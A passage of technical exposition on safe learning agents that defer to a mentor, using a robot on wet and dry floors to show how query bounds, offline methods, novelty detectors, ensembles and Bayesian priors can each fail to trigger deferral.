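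Under a simplified rule, the robot asks whenever it has no earlier answer for a floor within 0.05 of the current dampness, on a scale from 0 to 1. Any two floors it has asked about then differ by more than 0.05, so it asks at most 20 times, however long it works. If floors differ in three such respects and all three must match within 0.05, the limit is 8,000. With ten respects, the limit is about ten trillion, so the robot might in practice ask about almost every floor it meets.

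These mentor guarantees are for online learning, where the learner asks fewer questions over time because it stores each answer. A robot with a fixed dataset and no way to store answers would ask about a wet floor every time it encountered one. SPIBB works entirely offline, so it has only the baseline to fall back on.

Asking the mentor also takes time, but the theorems assume that the mentor's decision arrives before anything else happens. A robot waiting for a person to look at a camera image is standing still, which is safe on the real floor but breaks the robot on the mirror floor. Someone has to know in advance that waiting is safe, and for some machines, such as an aircraft in flight, it isn't.

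### Recognising that a state is unfamiliar

Deferral works only if something triggers it. The robot with two floors and a perfect sensor can defer whenever the count is zero. When the input is a camera image, almost every image is new, so the robot needs to measure how new each one is. ODAF assumes that its uncertainty measure is above a minimum at every unseen pair. The members of the bandit ensemble disagreed strongly about the unrecorded arm, but ensembles don't always do so.

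Suppose five models fit straight lines to the value of "go" on floors with dampness between 0 and 0.1, with enough data that the lines are nearly identical. If their slopes differ by at most 0.01, they will agree to within about 0.01 at a dampness of 1, where all of them may be badly wrong. The models agree because they share an assumption about how the value changes, and they would agree even if nobody had checked that assumption on wet floor.

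A detector will also raise false alarms. Suppose one start in a thousand is on wet floor, and the detector flags 95% of wet floors and 1% of dry ones. In 100,000 starts, it flags 95 of the 100 wet floors and 999 dry ones. That is about ten false alarms for each real one, and a mentor may start to answer them without looking. Raising the threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss more wet floors.

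A Bayesian agent doesn't need a separate detector, because its beliefs shift whenever observations fit one environment better than another. But its hypotheses must include the right environment, and the observations must differ between environments. If glare from the new lamps makes wet floor look exactly like dry floor, the visit counts are high, the models' predictions agree, and the nearest state where a mentor gave an answer seems close enough. The robot then goes ahead under every method described here, unless its prior already gives a high probability to a misleading camera.
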